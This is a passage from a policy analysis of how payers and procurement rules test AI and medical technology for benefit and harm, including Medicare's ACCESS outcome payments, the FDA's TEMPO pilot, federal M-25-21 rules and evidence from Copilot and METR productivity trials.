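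The refusals and failed trials were American and came about because the FDA demanded larger studies, so they do not show that a payer's reviewers caught what a weak safety regime had let through. Wild and colleagues used the Austrian reviews to find out what evidence existed around the time of the CE mark, and did not report which devices Austria then paid for. A refusal or failed trial also does not prove that a device was dangerous. The FDA has since approved Watchman and a later version of Symplicity.

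Judging how well health technology assessment (HTA) screens for harm requires comparing the rate of later withdrawals among the products that assessors recommended with the rate among those they refused. A list of cases can't settle the question. Suppose that an HTA body with no ability to detect danger has recommended 300 drugs and refused 60, and that each drug has a 2% chance of proving dangerous enough to withdraw. On average, six of the recommended drugs would be withdrawn, which would look like a bad record. There would also be a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) that none of the refused drugs were withdrawn, which would look like good judgment.

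Real data would be harder to interpret because few patients take a drug that their health service won't pay for. A rare injury may therefore never be discovered unless other countries use the drug widely.

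## Medicare's outcome payments for AI and the waiver of premarket review

Assessors in England and Germany usually judge products that have already passed some check under drug or device law. Since July 2026, Medicare has offered to pay for care that can include devices the FDA has not authorised, with half the payment depending on patients' results. This is the closest existing test of whether requirements to prove benefit can replace requirements to prove safety, although the FDA has kept several safeguards and expects to review the devices later.

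### How ACCESS pays

The payment programme is called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched it on 5 July 2026 and plans to run it for ten years. In *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, CMS officials Sutton and Shiff (2025) explain that Medicare normally pays for specific activities, such as appointments. That is a poor fit for an app that checks on a patient every day. Under ACCESS, Medicare pays a fixed sum per patient, and pays it in full only if enough patients reach measurable health goals.

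The payments go to healthcare organisations. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* allows a software company to receive them directly only if it enrols in Medicare as a provider and appoints a doctor as medical director. Patients choose whether to sign up. The first four tracks cover early heart and metabolic risks such as high blood pressure, established conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease, chronic pain, and depression or anxiety. CMS will add heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and smoking cessation in spring 2027, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026).

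CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* lists the payment terms that apply until the end of 2027. For a patient with high blood pressure, the organisation can earn $360 in the first year and $180 in a later year. Medicare's share of the $360 is $288, and the patient owes the rest unless the organisation waives it. Medicare pays half of its share in monthly instalments and holds back the other half until the year is over.

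To count as a success, this patient must finish the year with a systolic pressure (the upper number) below 130 mmHg, or at least 15 mmHg lower than at the start. There is also a weight target, and patients with high cholesterol or raised blood sugar have targets for those too. Missing one target, or reporting it late, makes the whole year a failure for that patient. If a is the share of patients who succeed, Medicare's payment per patient is

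$288 × max(0.5, min(1, 2a)).

An organisation therefore earns full payment once half its patients succeed, and 80% of it if only 40% do. Between 25% and 50%, each additional success adds $576, twice Medicare's payment for a single patient. Successes above 50% add nothing, which limits the temptation to treat patients too aggressively, but CMS intends to raise the threshold in later years. CMS also deducts money if too many patients get duplicate services elsewhere, but it applies only the larger of the two deductions.

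Patients can meet the target by improving on their own starting point, so organisations have less reason to turn away people in poor health. CMS will also publish a directory of each organisation's results, adjusted for differences in patients' risk. The directory will use the same clinical measurements as the payments, so it will show blood pressure but not injuries.

ACCESS is a loose benefit requirement. Organisations receive half the money regardless of results, though CMS can remove those with poor results. The targets compare patients with their own earlier results or with a fixed number, not with similar patients who had ordinary care. If a patient's true average blood pressure is 135 and submitted readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 8, the final reading has about a 27% chance of falling below 130 without any treatment. An organisation can also earn the full first-year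 rate for keeping a patient on target if another doctor referred the patient.

CMS's evaluation of the whole programme is a better test of benefit. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns one in ten applicants to a comparison group, who keep their normal Medicare care but cannot join the track they applied for until 12 months have passed. The evaluators will compare costs, use of care and health in the two groups, using data such as insurance claims and surveys. This could show whether ACCESS helps people, but Medicare pays each organisation without waiting for the results.

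### Devices that the FDA has not authorised

ACCESS does not itself relax device law. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* tells organisations to use devices that are legally marketed for the purpose, unless the FDA has agreed not to enforce its rules. Software that only promotes general wellness usually isn't a regulated device, so a program that encourages people to walk more may enter ACCESS without FDA review.

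For products that do count as devices, the FDA has set up a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The maker of an unauthorised device can ask the FDA not to enforce certain legal requirements, which is known as enforcement discretion. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, these can include premarket authorisation, the rules for experimental devices, and the agency's rules on informed consent and ethics committees. The waiver applies only when the device is part of care under ACCESS, so a company still needs authorisation to sell the same device to other patients.

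The FDA requires participating makers to be based in the United States and to have a finished product intended for outpatients under a clinician's supervision. The device must not present a potential for serious risk to health. The agency expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of the four original clinical areas, or roughly 40 in all. That limit does not cap the number of patients, so a popular device could reach a great many.

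Applicants do not have to send safety information with their first letter. The FDA follows up with some of them and lists what it would find helpful: data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, reasons to expect a benefit, a plan for reducing risks, and performance goals with a plan for analysing the results. It also suggests interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events and new risks. CMS also requires patients to give enhanced consent after being told that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data. Much of this is negotiable with each maker, so the screening could be fairly strict or fairly light.

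In July 2026 the FDA chose the first participant, Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors. According to FDA (2026), the Dexcom Glucose Health Program lets patients and clinicians track metabolic and nutritional data and get tailored guidance, including insights from AI. Dexcom intends it to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and it may also help people with prediabetes lower their HbA1c. The FDA will keep evaluating the program for its intended use during the pilot.

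Medicare's payments will provide little evidence of whether Dexcom's program lowers HbA1c. For a patient with prediabetes, the target is a final value below 6.5%, the level at which doctors diagnose diabetes. A patient whose HbA1c rises from 5.9% to 6.3% has got worse but still meets the target. The FDA can set more demanding goals for the pilot, and it will need to do so to learn whether the program works.

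### How far this is substitution

Legally, TEMPO postpones review. The FDA expects every maker to apply eventually for marketing authorisation, using data from the pilot and other information. Good results under ACCESS do not amount to authorisation, and CMS's payment for care that includes a device is not a finding that the device is safe.

In the meantime, though, a patient who uses one of these devices relies on the FDA's lighter initial check, a clinician's supervision, the maker's reports and Medicare's interest in the outcome instead of premarket review. A later full review comes too late for a patient the device has already injured. The length of the gap also matters, and it depends on the timetable the FDA settles with each maker. The eventual review may be modest, since some makers will probably use the lighter 510(k) route.

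Germany's trial listings for health apps postpone proof of benefit but still require the CE mark. By contrast, TEMPO lets the maker start treating Medicare patients before authorisation, while half of the payment for their care depends on results.

A pilot without injuries would only weakly support the substitution argument. The FDA is choosing devices that it already believes carry no serious risk, so it should expect few injuries however Medicare pays. A good record would suggest that the agency can safely delay full review for devices it has screened this way. Testing whether outcome payments alone can protect patients would require admitting devices without the screening, which nobody at either agency has proposed.

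### "Better than today"

In November 2026 CMS issued an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that the roadmap proposes a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness, and outcome-based payments for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. ACCESS would be one way to make these payments, and the administration wants to extend it to primary care. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as the evidence supports it.

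The roadmap acknowledges that AI systems invent facts, treat some groups unfairly and create privacy and security risks. CMS wants people to manage these risks actively, but also to weigh them against the "delayed access, inconsistent quality, and avoidable errors of the status quo". That is reasonable, because delay can also harm patients. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which assesses digital health products, notes that fewer than one in four American adults with high blood pressure have it under control. A regulator who delays a useful tool by a year leaves the rest at a higher risk of stroke.

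The standard's requirements depend on how CMS applies it. Suppose a tool prevents ten strokes and causes five serious falls among the same patients. If the tool only has to be better than present care overall, it passes, and the standard is a test of net benefit. If it has to be more effective than present care and at least as safe, it fails because of the five falls. This stricter version would itself be a safety requirement, with today's rate of harm as the limit.

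Either version needs figures for the harms of both ordinary care and the new tool. Researchers have studied the failings of ordinary care for decades, while a new tool's harms may be unknown. If an official compares only the known harms, any harm from the tool that nobody has looked for yet counts as zero, which favors the tool.

Stephanie Carlton, the deputy administrator of CMS and its chief clinical AI officer, wants to limit data collection. She said at an industry event in Washington that CMS didn't want to "build a whole quality industrial complex around reporting". It wanted only the data needed to make sure that the technology was working, was not causing harm and was better for patients than what they have today (Fierce Healthcare, *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*).

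It is fairly easy to choose a measure of whether a blood pressure tool works, because the tool is meant to change blood pressure. Nobody can write an equally short list of measures for harm, since the harms that matter most here are the ones nobody has thought of. But Carlton's position is more defensible at Medicare than it would be at a school district, because Medicare already receives a claim whenever one of these patients goes to hospital and can search those claims for harm without asking the organisations to report anything more.

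At the same event, a consultant, Marc Paradis, urged the audience to discuss what AI will be able to do rather than its present limits. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that they should discuss what evidence they need for decisions about safety and patient outcomes, and that AI should meet the same standards as other treatments. He added that healthcare continues over time and often extends beyond isolated tasks, which is a fair warning about a programme that bases most payments on readings from one year.

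PHTI's report, based on a workshop with insurers, health systems, technology companies and federal officials, puts the burden of proof on the seller. Its first principle is that payment is justified only when AI demonstrably improves on current care. The improvement can be in health, total cost or access, so a tool that saves money without improving patients' health would qualify. PHTI would count a saving as lower total cost only if outcomes were at least maintained. This rules out savings that worsen health, provided the chosen outcomes capture the harm.

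PHTI also wants prices to start high enough to encourage early adoption and then change as evidence accumulates, which means paying for some tools before much evidence exists. For AI that autonomously coaches people with high blood pressure, the report cites a 24-week pilot without a comparison group. PHTI followed up in October with a roadmap that treats evidence, coverage, payment and delivery as separate areas (Pennic, 2026, *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*).

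ACCESS may have more influence than its size suggests. PHTI reports that health plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt something similar by 2028. ACCESS pays $360 a year per patient, which doesn't cover much of a clinician's time, and PHTI points out that such low payment gives organisations a strong reason to automate.

The FDA is meanwhile working out how to review generative AI before it is sold. Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, called the fit between generative AI and the current review framework a "square peg and round hole". According to Fierce Healthcare's summary of an August 2026 FDA discussion paper, the agency would sort devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis would face less scrutiny than one that changes a prescription. The agency is also considering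 a "competency-based" evaluation that combines extensive benchmark tests with checks in real clinics, which Carlton compared to a medical degree followed by a residency.

Under these proposals, the scrutiny a device gets would depend on the consequences of its errors. ACCESS payments depend instead on how often patients benefit, so a device that helps 60% of patients and badly injures 1% could earn the full payment from Medicare. The FDA's approach would at least direct reviewers to those injuries.

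### A blood pressure coach that causes falls

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company enrols 2,000 patients in ACCESS on 1 January 2027, most of them in their seventies. Its AI coach reads a connected blood pressure cuff, reminds patients to take their pills and suggests higher doses, which a clinician approves. With the coach, 1,200 patients (60%) meet all their targets, but some patients' blood pressure drops too far, especially when they stand up, and they faint. Over the year, 60 patients have a serious injury from a fall, compared with the 40 who would have had one under ordinary care.

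The company receives full payment. Even if all 20 of the extra injured patients missed their targets because of their injuries, the success rate without those injuries would have been 61%, and Medicare would have paid the same. Some of the worst injuries may not count at all, because a patient over 65 who moves into long-term nursing home care seems to become ineligible for the blood pressure tracks, and CMS excludes patients who become ineligible from the calculation. If ten injured patients who were missing their targets left in this way, the success rate would rise slightly.

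The targets offer no protection against overtreatment because they have no lower limit. A systolic blood pressure of 100 counts as a success, just as 125 does. CMS asks for readings that follow clinical guidelines, including a period of seated rest, so a patient whose blood pressure drops sharply on standing can still meet the target.

One of the 20 might be a 78-year-old woman who breaks her hip on 10 July 2027. Several records would contain some trace of what happened.

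| Record | When it would arrive | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, and her own doctor | July 2027 | A broken hip in a woman on blood pressure drugs |
| Company's readings for CMS | About every three months | Blood pressure well below 130 |
| Company's report to the FDA, if the coach is in TEMPO | Perhaps every six months | Falls that the company has recorded as adverse events |
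| Medicare claims | Probably weeks or months after treatment | The fracture, and the drugs she was taking |
| Final reading, which decides payment | October 2027 to March 2028 | Target met |
| CMS's randomised evaluation | Probably 2028 or later | Any excess of fractures in ACCESS, if the evaluators look for one |

Her own doctor hears about the broken hip first and is most likely to lower the dose. ACCESS encourages the doctor's involvement by requiring the company to send the doctor a care plan at the start, if the patient agrees, and by paying the doctor about $30 to review an update. But one broken hip at 78 is not suspicious, and the doctor may have only two or three patients who use the coach. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told the Washington event about patients who walk in with a tremor or something else that makes a routine refill unsafe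 that day. A doctor who saw this woman in person might notice that she is unsteady, which a blood pressure cuff can't detect.

The company could see the pattern sooner than any single doctor. Its medical director must approve a written plan for identifying, reporting and dealing with safety concerns, including adverse events linked to treatment. If staff ask every patient about falls, they will have around 30 serious injuries on record by the end of June. To know that 20 would have been normal, they would need a comparison group, and they have little financial reason to find one. Under TEMPO, the company would report the same 30 injuries to the FDA, which would also need a comparison group to interpret them. The FDA could also decide that a coach that suggests doses is too risky for TEMPO, and excluding it would probably protect patients better than any of the reports.

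CMS has the best information. It says it will monitor claims and clinical data for signs of excessive treatment, and it can remove organisations that persistently overtreat. An analyst who listed every ACCESS patient with a systolic pressure under 110 and a recent fracture might find this company within months, but the analyst would first have to think of fractures. CMS evidently recognises the danger of falls in some settings, since it bars people at high risk of falling from the chronic pain track. The blood pressure tracks have no such rule, although an organisation may propose its own exclusions.

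The randomised evaluation would provide the missing comparison, but it is designed to judge the programme as a whole. With nine people in ACCESS for every one outside it, the company's 2,000 patients would have about 220 counterparts, who would suffer four or five serious falls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious falls from 2% to 3%, evaluators would need about 16,100 people using the coach and 1,800 in the comparison group. With groups of equal size, they would need only 7,600 people in total. If one in ten ACCESS patients used the coach, the average increase across the programme would be a tenth of a percentage point, and detecting it would take about 1.7 million people. Analysing the coach separately would require far fewer people, but evaluators would need to know which organisations use it. CMS may also reduce or end the randomisation after the first year.

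Some simple changes would help. CMS could set a lower limit for blood pressure, ask for an occasional standing reading, and add fracture rates from claims to its public directory. In its pain and depression tracks, CMS already asks patients whether, overall, they feel better or worse than when treatment began. The answer doesn't affect payment, but it can reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. CMS could add this question to the blood pressure tracks.

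One existing rule may give companies a reason to discourage a test that could reveal harm. The duplicate services that can reduce a company's payment include ambulatory blood pressure monitoring, in which a patient wears a cuff that takes readings through the day and night. If this woman's doctor ordered it because she felt faint, it might well reveal the overtreatment, but it would also count against the company. The deduction begins only when more than 10% of patients have had a listed service elsewhere, so the incentive is weak for any one patient.

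Even with these changes, CMS would learn about the falls only after patients had fallen. A premarket reviewer could have asked what the coach does when a patient's blood pressure reaches 105, and required the maker to prevent it from suggesting higher doses when the pressure is below some level. The reviewer might not have thought to ask, particularly under the 510(k) route, but the answer was available from the software's design before anyone had used it.

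## What government procurement rules demand of AI

Governments also buy a lot of AI outside medicine, and several have rules about what their officials must check. Some of these rules require someone to show that a product brings a benefit, and some require someone to look for harm.

| Rule | Proof of benefit | Search for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence tiers for American schools | A study with a significant effect, for some federal money | None |
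| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, English health service | None that affects the result | Clinical hazards, data protection, security |
| Memo M-25-21, US federal agencies | A statement of expected benefit, for "high-impact" AI | Testing, impact assessment and monitoring, for the same AI |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Canada | Results published after launch | Impact assessment and bias testing before launch |

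### Evidence tiers for American schools

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main federal law on American schools, ranks educational products and programmes by the quality of the studies behind them. The top tier requires "at least 1 well-designed and well-implemented experimental study" with a statistically significant effect on pupils' results or another relevant outcome. The second tier accepts a study that compares similar groups without random assignment, and the third accepts a correlational study that adjusts for differences between pupils. The fourth requires only a research-based reason to expect improvement and a plan to keep studying the effects. Schools must choose from the top three tiers when they spend certain federal funds for struggling schools.

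The tiers don't require companies to search for harm. A company that had run the Turkish experiment on AI tutoring without the exam could plausibly have claimed the top tier for the ordinary chatbot. In guidance issued in 2016, the Department of Education asks whether significant negative findings override the positive finding. That would help if somebody had published the exam results, but the company has no reason to hold the exam.

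A company could also meet a requirement for only one good study by luck. If it ran ten trials of a tutor that had no effect, there would be about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) that at least one showed a statistically significant improvement.

Other federal laws protect privacy by restricting what companies can do with pupils' records and young children's data, but they do not require anyone to check whether a product harms learning or wellbeing.

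### Safety checks in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria in 2021. Hospitals and other NHS buyers use this questionnaire to check that software meets "minimum baseline standards". The questions cover clinical safety, data protection, security, accessibility and how well the product exchanges data with other systems. The 2021 form also invited suppliers to describe the product's value, but assessors did not score the answer.

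For clinical safety, the criteria rely on two NHS standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that puts the software into use. Both must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. Staff record how each hazard could arise, how severe and likely it is, and what they have done to control it. They then explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable.

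For the blood pressure coach in the Medicare example, a safety officer would probably log "suggests a higher dose to a patient whose pressure is already low" as a hazard, and the company could deal with it before any patient fell. But the log contains only hazards that somebody thought of, and the supplier writes the first version.

A product can pass these checks and still be useless. Under the criteria, the buyer decides whether it is worth having, perhaps using NICE's evidence standards for digital tools. A safe but useless product wastes money that the NHS could have spent on treatment, so a safety requirement can't replace a benefit requirement either.

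### M-25-21 asks for both

The Office of Management and Budget's *Memo 25-21* (M-25-21; Executive Office of the President, 2025) requires American federal agencies to consider both benefit and harm, at least for their riskiest AI systems. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

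Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment must state the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, "supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis". It must also cover the quality of the data, the costs, and the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for problems, including unforeseen ones, and give people a way to appeal.

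Suppose an agency wants AI to check 200,000 benefit claims for fraud. About 4,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system catches 3,200 of them. It also flags 9,800 honest claims, or 5% of the total honest claims. The system would do very well on a benefit requirement based on fraud detected. Under M-25-21, the agency also has to consider what happens to the people whose honest claims were flagged.

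The benefit requirement is weak, because a paragraph explaining why the system ought to save time could count as "qualitative analysis". The agency doesn't have to show that the benefits exceed the harms, although it must stop using a system whose risks it can't properly reduce. The safety requirements are stronger but leave much to the agency's judgment. An agency that can't examine a vendor's model may send the vendor test data and accept the results the vendor returns. In a separate review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OMB's guidance does not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider.

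M-25-21 also has large exceptions. It does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact practices. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or hinder critical operations.

### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to look for potential harm before they launch a system. They must test the data for unintended bias and complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a risk score and places the system at one of four levels. A score of up to 25% of the maximum is level I, up to 50% is level II and up to 75% is level III. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

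A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about its safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. A system that scored 58% would drop from level III to level II, and the department could let it decide cases without a human. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself.

The directive also requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently a system meets the programme's objectives. This information comes from a system in use, so it can't prove the system's benefit before launch.

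Canada's rule covers systems that make an administrative decision about a client and those that make a related assessment, so a system is still covered if an official signs the final decision. In this respect the rule is harder to avoid than American rules, whose application often depends on how much the official relied on the AI.

### How agencies use the "high-impact" label

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put M-25-21's practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI in 41 agencies' inventories for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

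The missing fields in agencies' AI inventories are better evidence of poor records than of missing tests. Agencies had begun publishing the inventories in January, before the deadline, and some had probably done work they had not written down. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs later filled in the missing fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use. NASA had not finished the monitoring plan or independent review for its only high-impact use. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update when the article appeared.

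Agencies must disclose the waivers they grant, and the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats this requirement. They seem to have granted very few. FedScoop describes one, which let the Energy Department skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

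An agency may find it easier to decide that a system isn't high-impact than to waive the requirements for it. It has to recertify a waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, but it sends OMB its reasons for a lower classification only on request. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies' 2025 inventories listed 110 uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but that the agencies had decided were not. Brookings found 32 uses that had counted as risky in 2024 but did not in 2025, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

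Some of these decisions are surely right. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and such tools are seldom used to make decisions about people's rights. Others are harder to assess. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes a licence plate reader that immigration officers had used since September 2025. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security relabelled it a pilot, which can exempt it from the safeguards, and deleted the safeguard entries without explanation. The same update listed as retired a tool that officers had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond. The deadline may have prompted that retirement, but the department gave no reason.

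In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that most AI used in federal hiring is not high-impact, even when it evaluates applicants. The agency reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

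That argument works for applicants whose files the official reads. If AI ranks 1,000 applicants and the official reads the top 50, nobody has independently reviewed the other 950, and the ranking looks very much like the principal basis for rejecting them. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process, which is close to the test Canada uses.

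### Minutes saved by Microsoft Copilot

The effect of requiring proof of benefit depends on what officials accept as proof. British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, show how much the method of measuring benefit matters. In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Copilot in a trial across government. They said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, the Government Digital Service reported in June 2025.

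Over 220 working days, that comes to about 95 hours per person. If staff time costs £25 an hour, the saving is worth almost £2,400 a year, which would justify any plausible licence fee for an office assistant.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its 1,000 Copilot licences over the same three months. Users also reported saving time, and most were satisfied, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the department had become more productive. They also watched a small number of staff do set tasks with or without Copilot. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and made more mistakes.

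The two evaluations can both be right. Someone can save 26 minutes and use them for work that productivity measures don't capture, or for checking what the AI wrote. The number of people observed was also small, and current models are far better with spreadsheets than those of 2024. But users' estimates alone would not have revealed the errors in Excel, just as the Turkish pupils didn't notice they had learned less. An agency could probably still cite the 26 minutes as a "specific metric" under M-25-21.

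Buyers sometimes apply a stricter test. The Department of Veterans Affairs commissioned a tool called SoKat to find signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. It dropped the tool in January 2023, before full use, because the improvement over existing methods did not justify the extra cost. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which describes the case, adds that officials recorded no lessons from it, although the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention. Like a refusal under Norway's need clause, the decision also avoided any harm that undiscovered faults might have caused in full use.

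### How officials buy AI

M-25-22, a companion memo from April 2025, covers the purchase itself. It tells agencies to include contract terms on privacy, government data and intellectual property. According to GAO, it encourages them to test products before awarding a contract and to consider performance-based contracts, but requires neither. For independent evaluations, it recommends test data that the vendor can't see and that resemble the data the system will process in use. This is good advice, since a vendor that has seen the test data can tailor its product to them.

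GAO examined 13 federal AI purchases and found several that had bypassed the usual planning. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, acquired a chatbot because a vendor added it to maintenance software. Nobody had asked for it, so nobody had specified its intended benefit or what it must not do. Officials at the federal disaster agency used an existing contract to get AI for local hazard planning quickly, then found that its terms did not let them require testing after the award. Officials at the government's standards institute also told GAO that well-defined, universal tests of AI do not yet exist.

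A new GSA contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, should help with products that change after purchase. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the contractor must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the product perform worse. The government may test a language model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend its use at any time. But the government doesn't have to test, and an agency short of experts may seldom do so.

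American cities have even fewer resources. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build their own AI, so they bought it from vendors under long-standing rules that also apply to pencils and school buses. Those rules usually let staff skip most checks on anything below a set price, which includes free or cheap AI.

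The price of an AI system is a poor guide to its risk. Exempting purchases below a certain price from review is a sensible way to save effort on goods like pencils, where a small purchase can't do much damage. But a social worker who uses a free chatbot to summarise reports of child abuse could do far more harm than a $2 million system for mapping potholes, and under a price threshold only the pothole system would get a formal review. The chatbot would escape both a benefit requirement and a safety requirement if they applied only above that threshold.

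Johnson and colleagues also found that cities knew much less than vendors about the products and had little leverage to demand more. Some cities had begun to add AI-specific questions to their purchasing. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented, so smaller places may well check less than these seven.

### What purchasing power can and can't do

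Some researchers and campaigners see public purchasing as a way to enforce safety where no law does. Governments have long used contracts to pursue social aims, such as supporting minority-owned businesses. An agency can impose conditions on AI without waiting for a legislature, and a company that wants the contract must meet them. Once the company has built a safeguard or written a hazard log for the NHS, other customers may benefit at little extra cost. Purchasing conditions are especially attractive in the United States, where most AI needs no permission before sale.

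Other customers benefit from a safeguard the government requires only if the company sells everyone the same product. Suppose the safeguard would cost the company $1 million a year in lost private sales because it annoys some customers. If a separate version without the safeguard costs $3 million a year to maintain, the company will probably give everybody the safer one. If the separate version costs $300,000, only the government will get the safeguard. Software is often cheap to configure differently for each customer, so public buyers may have less influence over AI than over cars or buildings.

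American federal rules are not designed to protect an AI vendor's other customers. M-25-21 excludes regulation of AI that agencies do not use themselves. Will reports that the GSA clause generally doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses internally, as long as the contractor doesn't deliver the tool to the government or give the government access to it. An agency could buy a carefully tested version of a model while the same company sells a riskier one to landlords for screening tenants. The agency's officials have the duty and the budget to protect only their own programme.

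A public buyer can also use its power for aims other than safety. Earlier drafts of the GSA clause included "unbiased AI principles" and barred contractors from building "partisan or ideological judgments" into their models. After objections, GSA mostly replaced this language with a requirement that contractors make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The clause remains policy until the agency withdraws it or writes it into formal regulations, so a later administration could remove the safety terms without asking Congress.

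## What companies and hospitals check before they buy AI

No equivalent of M-25-21 specifies what an ordinary American company must find out before it buys AI, although privacy and employment law limit how it can use the product. The company mostly wants to know whether the purchase will pay for itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) describes the typical steps as gathering information, getting security and legal approval, and running a small pilot.

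### Pilot, questionnaire and contract

A phone company that wants an AI assistant to help its 2,000 call-centre staff answer customers might give it to 100 of them for six weeks, time their calls, ask whether they like it and count how many callers buy an upgrade. This pilot would expose an assistant that is slow, crashes often or gives such bad answers that staff stop using it.

The buyer's security department sends the supplier a questionnaire about where it stores data, who can read that data, whether it trains models on customers' conversations and how quickly it reports a breach. The answers can reveal a careless supplier, but they are the supplier's own account of its practices, and it can complete the questionnaire without testing the product.

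The lawyers then settle who pays if something goes wrong. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees, with exceptions for some kinds of loss. If the annual fees are $300,000 and the assistant's mistakes cost customers $4 million, the supplier might owe no more than $300,000. A contract can also require the supplier to report faults or accept an audit, but it mostly sets out who pays for harm that somebody has already found.

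All three steps could miss an assistant that wrongly tells some callers they must pay a fee to cancel. Calls get shorter and fewer customers leave, so the error improves the pilot's results, and callers who believe the answer don't complain. Six weeks is also too short to show whether new staff are failing to learn the tariffs, a problem similar to the loss of skill that researchers suspected in Polish endoscopists. If the assistant enters the wrong contract length in a customer's account, nobody may notice until the contract ends two years later.

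The company could look for all of these by checking the answers in 500 randomly chosen calls against its own policies, having some staff work without the assistant after six months, and auditing a sample of accounts. The manager running the pilot has little reason to pay for any of this if their job is to show a saving.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

A pilot that measures benefit badly can't screen out useless products, let alone harmful ones. A trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, showed how badly users can judge the benefit. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each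 one. Because the programmers defined the tasks first, AI could not improve the result just by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). A firm that spent $10 million a year on such work before adopting AI, and trusted its programmers' estimate, would have recorded a saving of $2 million when the work actually cost $1.9 million more.

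That slowdown occurred among experts using early-2025 tools on software they knew extremely well. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI than without it, and the new recruits needed 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the real improvement was probably larger, because some programmers refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided.

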